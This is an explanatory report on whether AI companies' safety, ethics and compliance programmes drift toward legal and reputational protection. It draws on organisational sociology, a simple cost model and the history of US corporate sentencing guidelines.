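# Do AI safety and ethics programmes in companies drift toward compliance and reputation management?

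## What safety, ethics and compliance programmes are, and what would count as drift

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to keep their products from doing harm. Some test whether a hiring tool scores women lower than men, or whether a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon. Others, in the legal department, work out what new laws require of the company. Critics argue that these programmes tend to drift over the years from preventing harm toward protecting the company from lawsuits and bad press. Defenders reply that the programmes have matured, spread into the rest of the company or gained the force of law. The two sides can disagree about the same company because quite different changes can look similar on an organisation chart.

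### Three kinds of programme

An ethics programme, which companies often call "responsible AI", consists of the staff and procedures a company uses to make its AI products fair, accountable and respectful of users. Its staff check whether a system treats some social groups worse than others, try to make its decisions explainable, and keep records of how colleagues built it. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), Rismani and Moon found seven types of role in this work, from data science and engineering to policy and social science.

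A safety programme aims to prevent serious harm from AI models, including misuse by criminals and loss of control, where a model acts in ways its operators cannot stop. Its staff measure dangerous capabilities, attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") and build safeguards.

Compliance programmes, which long predate AI, exist to keep a company within the law and to show that it tried. The American model comes from the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations. These reward companies for policing themselves and for demonstrating that they did (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2022). The Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013) requires a company to exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and to promote a culture of ethical conduct and respect for the law. A convicted company can receive a smaller fine if it can show that it had such a programme,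 whether or not the programme worked.

Liability, a company's legal responsibility for harm, is behind much of this and can lead to damages or a fine. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies. One pointed out that even a weak lawsuit can reach discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents, and embarrassing material may come out. That worry gives a company a reason to test its products, but also a reason not to record the results.

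Two companies now keep separate safety and compliance documents. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out its duties under California's new AI safety law in a compliance framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, made a similar change in May 2026. Its new governance framework covers its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond them.

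### Safety frameworks and safety reports

Both voluntary documents are safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published company policy that sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as centred on "if-then commitments", which require the company to respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI, for example, sets a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry at the point where a model meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat. It commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

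*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain conditions for halting a model's release and eight contain conditions for halting its development, though these counts don't measure whether companies keep their written commitments.

A safety report, which may be called a "system card" or "model card", is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. It shows outside readers part of a larger internal file. At OpenAI, staff write separate internal reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and an advisory group considers both before launch. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier release.

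Ethics principles and teams appeared in technology companies from about 2016 to 2018. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) attributes the field's growth largely to the "techlash", the public anger that followed scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. This origin matters for the argument about drift, because a programme founded in response to a scandal had reputation among its purposes from the start. Safety frameworks came later. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the time of GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the third version of Anthropic's framework.

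### An ordinary launch

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company releases an AI product. Staff first "map" the risks, then "measure" them, then "manage" them with safeguards, and reviewers look at the results before release. This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of the intended process than of how well it works in practice.

The development teams for two image generators named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks and filtered the training data accordingly. They tested the first model without safeguards, and it produced some harmful images. They then switched on filters for prompts and pictures, tested them with hostile prompts and added detectors where the filters fell short. In a final check, they found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even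 though it didn't mention them. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. They also produced paperwork, including a model card and a summary of training data that address European rules.

Product teams did most of this work. Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI joins in when a use could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure people or restrict their human rights. The office reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for a user. The agent must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group about three months before general release. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI releases and more than 450 of sensitive uses. These figures do not show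 how many launches the reviewers stopped or altered.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models. The company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

Programmes can sit almost anywhere in a company, and their position affects what they can do. A research group is free to look for unwelcome results but may have no power to delay a launch. Staff inside a product team are close to the launch decision but also face pressure to meet the deadline. Lawyers can often stop a release, though they look first for legal exposure, and policy or communications staff deal mainly with governments and journalists. Many programmes span several of these functions. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova and colleagues sought people who worked closely with product, policy or legal teams,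 and the lawyers they interviewed described work ranging from legal advice to ethical guidelines. At Microsoft, the president and chief technology officer lead a council of vice presidents, and "champions" inside the product groups handle the daily work.

### Six signs of drift

The test below is this report's own, not an established measure. It breaks drift into six things that an outsider, or at least a well-placed insider, could observe.

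| Sign | Closer to preventing harm | Closer to protecting the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Head of research or engineering, or the board | Head of legal, policy or communications |
| What triggers work | A harm that staff expect, even a lawful one | A new law, a lawsuit or a news story |
| Power over launches | The team can delay a launch and sometimes does | The team advises and product managers may ignore it |
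| Output | Changed products | Documents |
| Unfavourable findings | The company publishes them | The company withholds or softens them |
| Budget | It follows the risk of the products | It rises after a scandal and sinks when attention fades |

Drift is a change over time, so showing it requires measuring the signs in the table at the same company on at least two dates. The case is strong only when several signs move in the same direction.

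A team's reporting line is the easiest sign of drift to observe but probably the weakest, because a team that reports to the general counsel may still be the only one in the company with a real veto.

What prompts the work is more revealing. All 16 people whom Wang and colleagues interviewed named fear of bad press as a major motive for their company's ethics work. The interviews all date from the summer of 2023, so they cannot show whether the motive had grown. Legal motives are harder to judge, because a law may target the same harm that staff worry about. Microsoft uses its sensitive-use reviews partly as an early indicator of products that regulators may class as high-risk, which could be either sensible or the beginning of a change of purpose. Work that stops where the legal duty stops would count as drift. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary document paired with a legal one,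 and if the voluntary one shrinks over the years until it matches the legal one, the programme has drifted.

A programme may have the power to delay or stop a launch on paper but not in practice. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which companies describe their own practices, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. But *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do AI ethics work, and many of the studies describe managers pushing back when that work would cost money or delay a launch. A dated case of a delayed launch, with the reason for the delay, is better evidence of a programme's power than any clause in a policy.

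Documents can be valuable output, since a test report can persuade an engineer to change a filter. A useful way to judge them is therefore to check whether anything in the product changed afterwards, as it did after the trampoline prompt.

A company that publishes nothing about its ethics work may be hiding bad results, but it may also be doing real work. One company in the study by Wang and colleagues kept quiet about its ethics work because it feared that any public claim would invite attack. Outside review is one way to tell the difference. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company chooses.

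Budgets are the hardest to see from outside, and a small budget is not in itself a sign of drift. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues read mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. This complaint appears throughout, from the earliest studies to the latest, which suggests a constant shortage more than a decline.

### Four things that can look like drift

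The charge of "ethics washing" is that a company talks about ethics to improve its reputation without accepting limits on what it does. A programme that began this way cannot have drifted into it. The test is whether, in its first year or two, the programme ever changed a product, or held one back, at a cost to the company. Deng and colleagues cite early research in which organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for bias. If a programme began with that kind of work and still does it, it has not drifted, though critics are right about its current state.

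A company may instead cut the programme's staff and budget. The people who remain still choose their work by expected harm and fix products when they can, though they fix fewer. The public may be worse off than under drift, but the remedy is to restore the team's staff rather than change its mandate, as drift would require.

A company can also move safety or ethics work, for example by closing its central team and handing the tests to engineers in each product group. From outside, this resembles a cut, so one has to track the tasks instead of the organisation chart. The work has moved if a named person with allotted hours still runs the old team's fairness test and can take a bad result to someone above the product manager. If nobody runs the test, the company has made a cut, whatever it announced. A sincere move can also do damage. The 25 practitioners whom Ali, Christin and their co-authors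 interviewed for Stanford HAI described losing institutional knowledge and working relationships through frequent reorganisations.

Maturity is the explanation most easily confused with drift, because maturing and drifting programmes both add procedures. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, fairness testing before 2023 was mostly improvised by individual advocates, and since then many practitioners have described established in-house procedures. Some companies even count good documentation toward an employee's performance targets. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) includes a survey that places companies on a scale of such procedures. Companies at the lowest level have no framework for managing risk. Those near the top have a company-wide framework with checkpoints and responsible staff, and those at the highest level also have resources to keep it current. A company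 could reach the highest level even as its programme stopped affecting its products.

One way to tell maturity from drift is to measure the share of reviewed products that staff change or delay, and see whether it holds up as the forms multiply. A falling share is not conclusive, since teams that have learned the rules may bring safer designs to the review, so one would also want to know whether harm after release fell. The literature rarely contains such figures. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, and most examined older kinds of machine learning, not the generative models that now dominate the industry. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they see the subject up close but have an employer with a stake in it. The review does not treat the growth of procedure as proof of success, and warns that it can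 turn into "symbolic compliance" if it leaves product decisions unchanged.

Real cases will often be mixtures. A company might dismiss half of a central team, move a quarter of it to product groups and put the rest under the general counsel, all in the same week and in one announcement. Only the last group has clearly moved toward protecting the company, and even there it matters what those people work on a year later.

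## Theories of why such programmes change

Most theories of drift come from sociologists who studied government offices, schools and ordinary employers, often decades before companies hired AI ethicists. Some theories attribute drift to the habits of staff. Others attribute it to a company's need for outside approval, or to the way courts decide what counts as obeying the law. None of these theories depends on bad faith, and most could apply to a company full of sincere people. That makes them more useful than a charge of hypocrisy, but also harder to test.

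### Rules and survival as substitutes for the goal

The oldest explanation is about rules, and comes from a 1940 essay that the American sociologist Robert Merton reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organisation needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and to care about following them. It has to make them care more than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. In time the staff become loyal to the rules themselves rather than to their purpose. When an unforeseen case comes up, they apply the rules even where this defeats the purpose.

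One of the essay's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed under the American flag with an American expedition. They would not count the expedition's base as American soil because that would have meant taking a position on an international question. A similar case in an AI company might be a reviewer who checks that a product team has filled in every box on a fairness form when the product's main danger is fraud.

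Merton thought officials had particular reasons to be cautious, since they expected to stay for life and rose by seniority. Few technology workers are in that position. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the academic paper behind the Stanford findings on reorganisations, describes Silicon Valley companies as relatively flat and informal, with staff winning agreement more by persuasion than by rank. Merton's theory therefore probably fits a legal department with long-serving staff better than a research team that the company keeps reorganising.

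The sociologist Philip Selznick, who built on these ideas, thought that the mere work of keeping an organisation going could push its goal aside. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him the claim that running any organisation creates problems with "no necessary (and often an opposed) relationship" to its original goals. Staff turn to these problems because they are close at hand, and spend more and more time and thought on them until solving them is what the organisation actually does. An ethics team, for instance, has to defend its budget, replace people who leave and keep product managers willing to answer its emails. If these tasks take up all its time, they become its real goal, even if the goal in its charter is different.

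Selznick's best-known case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency for regional development. The agency brought local groups into its work to win their support, a tactic called co-optation. According to *75*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Selznick, the groups helped the agency advance its goals but also reshaped them, and the agency's actions came to favour some constituents over others. Selznick did not condemn all co-optation, but in a talk fifty years after his book on the agency, he warned against letting it compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals. The talk is reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015).

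An ethics team has to make a similar bargain. It needs the goodwill of product managers, and the easiest way to earn it is to work on problems they already want fixed. The team may then gain influence while becoming less useful. An outsider would find it very hard to tell such a team from one that starts with easy problems so that colleagues will listen to it about the hard ones.

### Structures that bring legitimacy

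Merton and Selznick both wrote about organisations that start with a real purpose and lose it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, did not assume that starting point, and asked why organisations have so many offices and procedures that do little to coordinate work. They argued that people come to believe a proper organisation has certain parts, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organisation with these parts finds it easier to raise money, reassure its staff and answer a charge of negligence, while one without them looks careless even if its work is good. No Smoking signs, for example, help protect an organisation from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them.

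The parts of an organisation that look right may not help with the work, and general rules often suit particular cases badly. Close inspection would only document the mismatch. Managers therefore let daily work diverge from the official structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and record activity instead of results, as hospitals do when they count treatments and ignore cure rates. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies also find it more comfortable to accept credentials than to inspect. This theory would explain why companies are reluctant to test their own programmes.

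This theory explains why a gap between policy and practice might exist from the start better than why it would grow. It suggests that programmes change when outsiders change what they expect of a responsible company. If they stop expecting ethics principles and start expecting safety frameworks, companies will publish safety frameworks, and engineers may carry on as before. The theory also suggests that companies in one industry will look more alike on paper than in practice. The spread of similar safety frameworks to a dozen AI developers in little more than two years fits this well, but companies may also have copied the format because it is useful.

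Meyer and Rowan offered an argument with illustrations, mostly from schools and hospitals, and closed with hypotheses for others to test. They declined to say whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Later writers have sometimes read the theory as an accusation of deceit, which goes further than the evidence. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned, so a gap alone is poor evidence of motive.

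### When staff follow the policy and the harm continues

Suppose a company's policy requires staff to test every hiring tool for bias before release. Staff might skip the test, in which case practice doesn't match policy. But they might also follow the policy every time without preventing the harm, because the employers who buy the tool set their own cut-off scores and continue to reject more women than men.

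Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this second failure a gap between means and ends. They argued that it has become the more common and more consequential form of decoupling. Outsiders now demand transparency and can often find out whether a company follows its policy. A company that ignores it looks dishonest, so it has good reason to comply. It is much harder to find out whether the policy achieves anything.

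Ali and colleagues take from the same article three conditions that make this gap more likely: outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and outside demands are fragmented. They consider AI ethics a good candidate. Safety programmes may be an even better one, because the disasters they prevent can rarely be counted. A team can count the tests it ran, but if nobody builds a weapon, it can rarely tell whether its safeguards stopped someone or nobody tried.

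The theory also describes a change over time. Bromley and Powell list three consequences of trying to monitor work whose results are hard to see: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources often move away from the core goal. In an AI company, for example, managers who can't tell whether a bias test works might ask for reports on it. The reports would take up staff time without showing whether the test works, so managers might reorganise the programme and ask for different reports. After a few years, staff could be spending most of their time on reporting even though they still care about the harm, and the organisation chart would look like that of a mature programme.

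A programme can fail to achieve its goal even when the company makes a serious effort. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which set up a system to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain and provided local training. Many years later, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

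Stricter monitoring can narrow the gap between policy and practice, but it may widen the gap between practice and results. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus ends in opaque institutional fields*, argued that this second gap arises especially in fields where practices, causes and performance are hard to understand and chart. Athanasopoulou and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that heavy pressure to comply in such a field pushes companies toward uniform "best practices" when their problems call for local solutions. This is an objection to correcting drift with a standard checklist. An AI company that must run a prescribed test, for example, has less time to devise a better one.

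Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The water utility and one of the mining companies came closer to their social and environmental goals than the other two did. All four ranked their outside pressures in the same order, with regulation first, so the type of pressure did not explain the difference. Staff at the two more successful companies investigated what was happening at particular sites and changed their practices accordingly, while the other two companies gathered information to standardise practices across the whole business.

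A comparison of four companies can't establish that experimenting caused the better results, and the researchers judged success partly by what managers and local people thought of it. Still, the comparison suggests checking whether an unexpected result at an AI company changes the next test. Microsoft staff worked this way when they tightened a filter after the trampoline prompt. Outsiders find experiments harder to evaluate than a uniform procedure, as the researchers acknowledge, so the programmes that work best may also be the hardest to audit.

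### Vague law and the structures that satisfy it

Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and sociology, gave the law a larger role than the theories discussed so far, which treat it as one source of pressure among others. Her theory of legal endogeneity describes how courts and regulators base their idea of compliance on structures that companies have already built. She developed it from the history of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination at work.

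The process begins with a vague law. The Talking About Organizations podcast episode *110*, on Edelman's work, explains that the Act barred employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant.

Executives knew little about civil rights law in detail, so they relied on personnel managers and diversity consultants. Dobbin, in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), a review of Edelman's book, says that these advisers exaggerated the legal risk so that companies would buy their compliance measures. The advisers need not have been cynical, because they lost very little by warning of a lawsuit that never came but could lose a client by failing to warn of a real one.

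Companies then adopted policies, training and grievance procedures, and shaped them to suit how managers already liked to work. When employees sued, defence lawyers offered these structures as proof that the company had treated people fairly. At first, judges mentioned grievance procedures only occasionally. Later they treated them as relevant, but not enough to clear an employer. In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence in some harassment cases. After that, Dobbin writes, a judge could ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure and "check the box". Regulators and legislators also took up the structures, and managers elsewhere came to regard them as obligatory.

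Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, supported the last part of this account with a study of court opinions, and concluded that many of the policies were largely symbolic. Dobbin grants that such measures sometimes promote opportunity, but thinks they persist because they work in court. It is still unclear when they would work outside court, a question that *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another discussion of the book, leaves to future research.

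If Edelman is right, passing a law may not prevent drift and could even speed it up. The American sentencing guidelines already reward companies that can show they have a compliance programme. A statute that required AI developers to take "reasonable" care, without specifying the tests, would encourage judges to look at what developers already do. Some of what they do is sensible, but judges might ask only whether a company had a safety framework. The process took 34 years from the Civil Rights Act to the decisions of 1998, however, and AI safety laws are so new that only its early steps could have happened yet.

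### What the company stands to lose

A simpler explanation relies only on the company's limited budget. Suppose a company values a project at H × a, where H is the harm the project would prevent and a is the share of that harm the company would otherwise bear through damages, fines or lost customers. The projects and figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a company can fund only one of two projects that cost the same. Project A would stop its chatbot from helping fraudsters write convincing letters, which would prevent $50 million of harm. The company would bear only 2% of that harm, because the victims are mostly strangers who will never learn which chatbot wrote the letter. Project B would stop the chatbot from insulting its own users, which would prevent $5 million of harm. The company would bear 60% of that harm, because offended users cancel their subscriptions and talk to journalists.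 To the company, A is worth $50 million × 2% = $1 million and B is worth $5 million × 60% = $3 million, so it funds B even though A would prevent ten times as much harm.

That describes a company at one point in time. It becomes drift if the company once let its staff choose projects by H alone, as a rich company with a small team of enthusiasts might, and later required a financial justification for every project. This can happen without anyone changing their opinion about fraud. A scandal could have a similar effect, because it raises the value of a for whatever harm is in the news and draws staff toward work on it.

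Now suppose a new law lets fraud victims sue, and the company's share of that harm rises to 10%. Project A is now worth $5 million to the company, so the company chooses it, as it would at any share above 6%. The company is protecting itself from lawsuits, just as critics say, and this has moved its staff to the project that prevents far more harm. A law's effect on a programme therefore depends on which harms the law makes expensive for the company.

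Edelman's theory suggests how this remedy could fail. Suppose Project C, a policy manual and an annual training course, prevents no fraud but persuades judges that the company took care, and so brings the company's share back down from 10% to 2%. On $50 million of harm, that saves the company $4 million. If C costs over $1 million less than A, the company gains more from C. Once C is in place, A is worth only $1 million again, and the company prefers B to A, as it did before the law. Liability pulls a programme toward larger harms only where reducing the harm saves the company more, net of cost, than reducing its share of the blame.

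A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes a $500 billion disaster, it can pay for at most a tenth of the harm, whatever a court orders. Even strict liability would therefore give the company too little financial reason to prevent the catastrophes that safety programmes most aim to prevent.

### The charge of ethics washing and a reply

The critics who popularised the term "ethics washing" focused more on what programmes are for than on how they change. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) argued that talk of ethics had become an easy alternative to law. A company can choose its own ethical principles, interpret them itself and drop them when they become inconvenient, but it can do none of this with a statute. Wagner called for conditions such as outside participation, independent oversight and a clear account of how a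 company's commitments relate to existing law, rather than dismissing ethics as worthless.

Ben Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argued that ethics work in technology tends to be vague and toothless, and to concentrate on individual engineers and product design. Questions about the business, such as whether the company should build the product at all, then fall outside the programme. Ali and colleagues cite a similar criticism, that many published AI principles assume companies will build the systems and that the systems will change society. They also cite critics who think in-house research "tames" ethics and turns it into a way to protect the company's reputation.

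Elettra Bietti (2020) accepted much of this in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* but thought that critics had gone too far and begun to treat ethics as nothing more than a public-relations device or an ethics board. In Bietti's view, that repeats the companies' mistake of treating ethics as a tool. Moral philosophy is a way of asking whether a practice, including self-regulation, is justified. People who reject ethics altogether give up the means of explaining what is wrong with ethics washing.

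That defends moral argument well but ethics teams less well, because one can value philosophy and still doubt that people can do it properly as company employees. A better argument for the teams is that employees can examine a model before release, when outsiders usually can't, and can fix small faults that no legislator would think of. Rejecting all company ethics work would end these fixes as well as the publicity.

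Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the programmes. If a company's ethics work persuades a government to put off a good law, every harm the law would have prevented counts against that work, and a few better filters won't outweigh those harms. If no law was coming, the filters are a gain, even if the company paid for them out of vanity. Both sides therefore need to know how close regulation was at the time, which they can't learn by studying the ethics team alone.

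### How a programme might recover

The sociology that explains decoupling also suggests how people might undo it. Ali and colleagues describe AI ethics workers as "institutional entrepreneurs", people who try to change an institution and make the change stick. To succeed, they have to identify something the organisation does badly, persuade colleagues that a particular alternative is better, and then gather enough allies in different teams to make it normal. If this works, the official policy starts to describe what people do, which the researchers call "recoupling".

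The theory assumes that these people have enough resources, which an ethics team may lack. While the repair depends on friendships and persuasion, it can also disappear when a few people leave. If a newcomer ran the test without knowing who first argued for it, that would be a sign that the repair had outlasted its founders.

Recovery could also start from a promise that the company never took very seriously. Meyer and Rowan noticed that staff who publicly support the official story also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". A company might publish a safety promise to impress outsiders, then hire people who came because of the promise and quote it in meetings. A manager who later wanted to ignore it would face a row with the staff and possibly a news story. In terms of the earlier example, the promise has raised *a*.

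Promises about the future may be especially awkward for the company that makes them. Meyer and Rowan argued that promising reform implies that an organisation's present arrangements are not good enough. A developer that says its next model will need stronger safeguards also gives critics a standard for judging that model. But the promise binds the developer only if somebody notices a breach and can make the company regret it. Companies can also rewrite a voluntary promise before it becomes burdensome, or say nothing, like the company in the interviews by Wang and colleagues that kept its ethics work quiet.

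### What each theory predicts

Nearly all these theories are consistent with more paperwork, so an increase in paperwork doesn't show which theory is right. The table lists more specific predictions and the evidence that would count against each.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules replace the goal | Staff apply old checks to new products that the checks do not suit | Staff rewrite or drop checks that find nothing |
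| Survival replaces the goal | A team chooses easier problems after it loses money or allies | The team keeps raising unwelcome problems and suffers for it |
| Structures bring legitimacy | Rival companies publish similar policies while their practices differ | Companies invite inspections that could embarrass them |
| Means and ends come apart | Staff follow the policy and procedures multiply, but the harm does not fall | Harm falls after staff change a practice |
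| Legal endogeneity | Vague laws produce policies and training, which courts later accept as proof of care | Judges ask whether the measures worked |
| H × a | Spending follows the company's exposure to each harm | The company pays to prevent large harms for which it would never have to answer |
| Insiders reconnect policy and practice | Products change where ethics staff have allies | Products change only after outside pressure |
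| Empty promises come to bind | Somebody cites an old promise and a launch slips | The company rewrites each promise as soon as it becomes costly |

Some of these explanations predict different responses to a new liability law. The H × a account predicts that companies will move staff to work on the harms that the law has made expensive, and will change products within a budget cycle or two. Edelman's theory predicts policies and training courses from the start, and fewer product changes once judges begin to accept the documents as evidence of compliance. Both could be right about the same company ten years apart, so a study that stopped after two years might report a success that later disappeared.

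## How ethics and compliance programmes changed in other industries

Large American companies were hiring ethics and compliance officers a generation before technology companies hired AI ethicists. That left plenty of time for drift, but the history provides limited evidence of whether it happened because researchers have rarely followed a single programme's mandate over the years. Instead, they have counted ethics offices, dated their creation, and examined how judges evaluated the programmes.

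These older programmes dealt mainly with employees' conduct, such as fraud or harassment, much of which was already illegal. An AI ethics team often has to argue that something legal is harmful, which probably makes the team easier for managers to ignore.

### A discount that courts almost never give

The US Congress ordered a reform of sentencing in 1984, amid complaints that companies could treat small fines as a business cost. It created the Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, and those for organisations took effect on 1 November 1991. The Commission did not begin with the idea of rewarding compliance programmes. According to Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, witnesses at its first hearing on organisations, in June 1986, mentioned such programmes only as something a court might impose on a convicted company during probation. Nobody proposed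 a smaller fine for a company that already had one.

That proposal came up at hearings about two years later, according to the Commission's thirty-year review, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). A working group of private defence lawyers then recommended penalties that would give companies a reason to prevent crime. Witnesses from the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and several companies' legal departments testified about what a successful programme contains. Business representatives therefore helped shape the definition of compliance before it took effect, whereas in Edelman's account of civil rights law employers did so afterwards.

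Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024), a judge calculates the range for a company's fine from a base fine and a culpability score. The base fine is generally the greatest of the company's gain from the crime, the victims' loss and a figure in a table. The score goes up if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it, or if the company has a recent record of similar misconduct, broke a court order or obstructed justice. It comes down if the company had an effective compliance and ethics programme, reported the crime, cooperated or accepted responsibility. The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which the judge applies to the base fine to get the range.

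Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and eleven of them received the reduction for an effective programme. None of the eleven had reported its own crime to the authorities. For seven of them, the judge also added points because people with authority in the organisation had taken part in the crime or tolerated it.

The figure of eleven makes the discount look slightly rarer than it was, because the rules for calculating fines don't cover environmental crimes, which made up 24% of the cases, or most food and drug offences. Judges applied the rules to 2,421 organisations, and about one in 220 of those got the discount, which is still very few given that it is supposed to have persuaded American companies to police themselves.

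Roughly nine in ten of the convicted organisations had no compliance programme, and Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of one may contribute to prosecution. The evidence for this is weak because some 70% of the offenders had fewer than 50 employees, and a firm of that size is unlikely to have a compliance department whether or not it breaks the law. Testing the suggestion would require comparing the offenders with similar firms that prosecutors never charged. The sentencing records could also omit successful programmes, because a company would never appear in them if its programme prevented a crime or persuaded prosecutors not to charge it.

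The records show that the share of offenders with some kind of programme stayed below 20% every year until 2018 and had reached 58% by 2021. Courts sentenced only 90 organisations that year, so a few cases could move the figure noticeably, and prosecutors may have changed which companies they pursued. But having a programme clearly no longer distinguished the companies that stayed out of court from those that didn't.

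Judges rarely gave the discount, so companies must have had other reasons to build programmes. One was the chance of avoiding a criminal charge, which for most companies is worth far more than a smaller fine. In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, adopted a similar approach in 2001, and the health department's inspector general had already begun to write model programmes for hospitals and other providers. Avoided charges are much harder for researchers to count than reduced fines.

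The Commission has rewritten its description of a good programme twice. In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the Commission to check that its guidelines were tough enough on corporate crime. From 2004, the revised guidelines referred to a "compliance and ethics program" instead of only compliance. They required training for senior people as well as ordinary staff, and asked companies to encourage ethical conduct in general. In 2010 the Commission opened the discount to organisations of all sizes and encouraged them to give compliance staff direct access to the board.

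The official mandate widened from catching crimes to promoting ethics, and the reporting line moved closer to the top, which on paper is the opposite of drift toward compliance. But the Commission was revising a template, and a company could follow it by changing its compliance officer's title and adding an hour to the annual training, so finding out what happened inside companies requires asking them.

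### What companies had built by the 1990s

The management researchers Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran surveyed the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American industrial and service companies, and 254 replied. Of these, 78% had a code of ethics, 51% had a telephone line for ethical concerns and 30% had an office for ethics and legal compliance. Nearly two-thirds of the offices dated from the 1990s. That fits the idea that the guidelines prompted companies to act, though more than a third of the offices were older than the guidelines.

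The offices and officers often had little to do. The University of Delaware's summary of the survey reported that 137 companies had made one officer formally responsible for ethics, but more than half of these said the officer spent a tenth of their time or less on it. Only 19 companies had an ethics officer who worked on it almost full-time. A quarter of the telephone lines received at most one call a month per 10,000 employees. Those companies may have had few problems, but it seems at least as likely that employees didn't know about the line or didn't trust it. Weaver saw reason to believe that many of the programmes were superficial.

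Three-quarters of the companies did not reply to the questionnaire, and those with good programmes had more reason to reply, so programmes were probably weaker overall than these figures suggest. Even so, the figures aren't evidence of drift. Most of the offices were only a few years old, and an officer who gives ethics half a day a week may never have given it more.

In *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), the same three researchers used survey answers and archival data on Fortune 500 companies to try to explain why the programmes differed. They looked at scope, meaning how much of a formal programme a company had, and orientation, meaning whether the programme relied more on compliance, with rules and punishment for breaking them, or on values that employees were supposed to share. Scope depended more on outside pressure, and orientation depended more on top managers'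 commitment to ethics.

Outside pressure seems to have led companies to expand their ethics programmes without determining what kind of programmes they became. This challenges the common view that regulation turns ethics into box-ticking. If AI companies behave the same way, a new law will enlarge their programmes, but whether the extra staff spend their time on rules or on judgment will depend more on who runs the company, so replacing the chief executive might affect drift more than changing the law.

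The survey can't show that, however, because it compared different companies at one time. It tells us little about what would happen to a values programme once a company's committed managers left. The influence could also have run the other way, with values programmes leading managers to care more about ethics, or at least to talk as if they did.

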